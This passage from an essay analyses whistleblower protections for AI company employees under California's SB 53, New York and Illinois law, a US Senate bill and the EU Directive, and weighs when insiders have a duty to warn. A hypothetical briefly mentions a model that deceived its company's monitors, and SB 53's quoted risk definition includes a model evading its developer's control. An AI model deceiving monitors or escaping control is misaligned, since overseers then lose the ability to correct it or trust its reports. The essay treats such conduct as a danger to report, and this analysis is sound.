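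A 10 percent chance that everyone dies is surely substantial, but it may not be specific. Courts applying the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger", to US government employees have looked at how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be, and they have been reluctant to protect people who report remote or ill-defined dangers. A cracked pipe in a particular reactor is specific, but Evan Hubinger's estimate is about systems nobody has built, which might cause a catastrophe at any time in the next decade and in ways nobody can describe in detail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) likewise says that an insider may struggle to prove such a danger, because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them.

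### A test based on what the disclosure would achieve

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a broader test from H. Wu's proposal for AI whistleblowing rules. It would also protect someone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this test for contractors on a possible US government project to build human-level AI, but legislators could also apply it to private companies.

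The existing test depends mostly on *p*, the probability of catastrophe, and on how precisely the insider can describe the danger. The proposed test depends on whether *r*, the fraction of the danger that disclosure removes, is above zero. An employee who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 percent could pass the proposed test by reporting a skipped safety test to a regulator who can order the company to run it.

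The belief that a public post will lower the risk is much harder to justify, because there is so little evidence about what warnings achieve. The proposal also sets no minimum for *r* and leaves out *F*, the harm a disclosure does to other people. Someone might sincerely believe that publishing a company's training methods would help a more careful rival catch up, and claim protection for giving away the company's most valuable secrets. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a reasonable belief that the disclosure would reduce the risk significantly, and by protecting only the disclosure of information needed to achieve that.

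### What California protects

The whistleblower section of SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger and Samuel Marks probably qualify because of their safety work. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably did not qualify even before he resigned. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

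Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect talking to a journalist or posting online. The public may not learn much from the protected reports either, since they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish a yearly summary of the reports without names.

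The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which a model:

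- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of fifty people is far below the catastrophes that most of these insiders fear. The definition also refers to a *risk* of harm, and a 10 percent chance of extinction could easily count as material. But insiders with only a general fear are still unlikely to qualify, because the danger must also be specific.

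SB 53 gives covered employees a fairly strong position in court if they suffer retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. It can also order temporary relief while the case continues, which could be especially valuable to someone whose visa depends on the job.

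### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. Legislators removed that section from the version she signed in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower protection and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

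Insiders in New York will have to rely on the state's general law, which protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. They must make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as when the danger is imminent and serious (*NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). The law also protects testimony at a public body's hearing on the matter, so an open hearing may let an insider reach the press and public with some legal protection.

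Illinois goes further. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on the same day as New York's law, largely copies California's protection for safety staff and adds Illinois's emergency management agency as a recipient of their reports. But it leaves out California's rules on legal fees and the burden of proof, and creates no new right to sue, so a mistreated employee would probably have to sue under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

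That older act protects any employee, not just safety staff, who in good faith tells a government agency or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger." SB 315 adds protection for good-faith disclosures of violations of the new AI law. Unlike nearby clauses, this one doesn't list recipients, so an employee could argue that it covers telling a newspaper. The company could reply that legislators would have mentioned the press if they had meant to include it. No court has ruled on this, and the clause applies only to violations in any case.

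The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is only a bill. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people at the company with authority to act, but not those who go to the press. Protected reports would cover violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". A person who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

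A group of senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, with a companion planned in the House of Representatives (MeriTalk names its sponsors). Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, shows no progress since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Congress could also weaken protection by overriding state AI laws, as the White House has urged.

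### Going public in the European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive covers former workers and contractors, and requires people who report to have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can also complain to a market surveillance authority.

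The AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk of losing control. An insider can therefore report a company that neglects this work, even if nobody has been hurt and nobody can say how likely a disaster is. But an insider who thinks the company follows the rules and the rules are too weak has no obvious breach to report.

Unlike the American laws, the Directive protects some disclosures to the press. A person may go public after reporting to an authority that fails to take appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for example because it could cause irreversible damage, which would include human extinction. They may also do so if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach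 or if reporting to it would risk retaliation. But an American employee of an American company may not be able to use a European country's employment law, even if the company sells its models there.

### An engineer with a 10 percent estimate

Suppose an engineer who trains models at a large AI company in San Francisco thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade. She doesn't know of any laws being broken, and she wants to post her estimate on X under her own name.

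| Law | Could it protect a report of danger when no law is broken? | Does it protect a post or press interview? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for safety staff, if the danger is specific and substantial | No |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No, but it protects testimony at a public body's hearing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No |
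| Illinois law, with the changes due in January 2027 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Unclear for violations of the AI law, and no for other dangers |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes, if the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Generally no, because it requires a breach | Yes, under certain conditions |

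SB 53 does not protect her post, because she does not work on safety, her fear is too general and X is not one of the permitted recipients. Moving to the safety team and writing to the attorney general would solve two of those problems, but her estimate would still be too general. The federal bill would not protect her post either. If the post urged legislators to regulate AI, she might have some protection under other California laws, which limit employers' power to punish political activity. Otherwise the company could probably dismiss her for it. Publishing the post still would not be a crime, and she would be free to do so unless a contract forbade it.

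Now suppose she is on the safety team and knows that a model deceived the company's monitors in July. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company has told no authority and plans to give the model more access in March. SB 53 requires developers to report such incidents within 15 days, so she can tell the attorney general about both a violation and a specific danger. She doesn't need to mention her 10 percent estimate. If she also posts the estimate on X, SB 53 protects her report to the attorney general but not the post.

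### Contracts and company policies

A confidentiality agreement restricts which facts an employee may reveal, but a non-disparagement agreement is a bigger obstacle to warning about risks because it restricts even criticism based entirely on public facts. OpenAI dropped its lifelong non-disparagement clause after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign it, but other companies can still write similar ones. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage current and former AI employees from coming forward.

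SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A clause against criticising the company in the press could still be enforceable, because press interviews are not protected reports. Under the federal bill, employees could not sign away their protections, but those protections don't cover press interviews either.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Federal law gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An insider who gives the same secret to a journalist, or who suspects a danger but no violation, cannot rely on that immunity. Some people take the risk anyway. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Christopher Wylie risked being sued for breaking confidentiality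 agreements when he revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

Under SB 53, large AI developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, and the company must send them monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure internal channel. But the channel can stay entirely within the company, whereas the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter asked for one that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. Anonymity may also offer little protection if only three people saw the test result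 in the report.

A company can protect its employees more than the law requires, for example by promising not to punish them for public opinions that reveal nothing confidential. Before relying on such a promise, an insider should ask a lawyer whether it is legally binding, whether the company can change it without notice, and whether it covers former employees and their shares.

### Whether the law should protect more

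The best argument for wider protection is that AI may become dangerous faster than legislators can ban the dangerous conduct. By the time an activity is illegal, it may be too late for a warning to help. Regulators also can't resolve a complaint like Coxon's, that lawful work is too dangerous, because their job is to enforce the law. Only legislators can change the law, and voters can press them to do it, so an insider with this complaint has good reason to speak publicly.

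Opponents worry about trade secrets and security. A leaked training method could save a competitor years of work, and a leaked weakness in a company's defences could help someone steal a model. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, if the government keeps it secure. They also recommend warning those who can fix a vulnerability before publishing the details. Concerns about trade secrets and security are good reasons to limit protection for people who publish secrets, but not for people who report them confidentially or state an opinion that reveals none.

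Wider protection may also encourage weak claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might post a warning about extinction and then call the dismissal retaliation. The company could struggle to disprove this under a burden of proof like California's. Honest warnings may become less convincing if employees risk nothing by speaking, although the public would hear from more people who truly fear a catastrophe.

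A reasonable compromise would be to give the broadest protection to confidential reports to a competent authority, even about uncertain dangers. The law could also protect honest public statements of opinion that reveal no secrets, and allow insiders to publish confidential evidence only if the authorities fail to act or there is no time to wait. Protecting opinions would make it harder for a company to dismiss someone who damages its reputation with poorly supported claims. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring speakers to have a reasonable basis for their claims and to present them as judgements.

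### How legal protection changes duty

Legal protection lowers *C*, the insider's loss from speaking, and so can turn an optional warning into a duty. In the earlier example with *M* at 100, a warning that saves 40 lives on average was optional because the threshold for a duty was 70. If a new law reduces the insider's loss from the equivalent of half a death to a tenth of one, the threshold falls to 30 and the insider has a duty to warn.

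The law would have to remove more than 60 percent of the personal loss from speaking to have that effect here. A right to sue may not be enough, because a dismissed employee may wait years for compensation, and a court can't make former colleagues friendly or force other companies to offer work. The duty also extends only to the kind of disclosure that has become safer. SB 53 makes it safer for a safety researcher to tell the attorney general about a hidden incident, so the researcher now has less excuse for not telling. It does little to protect a researcher who posts on X, so it creates no new duty to post.

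A legal right to speak does not make speaking wise. An insider might be legally entitled to send an agency full details of a security weakness, but doing so would be reckless if the agency could not keep them secret and a short description would be enough. The law may protect the report even when *F* is greater than the good the report does.

Speaking is not wrong just because the law does not protect it. Legislators leave some disclosures unprotected because courts would struggle to judge them, because companies objected, or because nobody thought of them. Before New York amended its law, an employee there could report tax evasion and have no legal protection against retaliation, but reporting it was no more wrong then than it is now.
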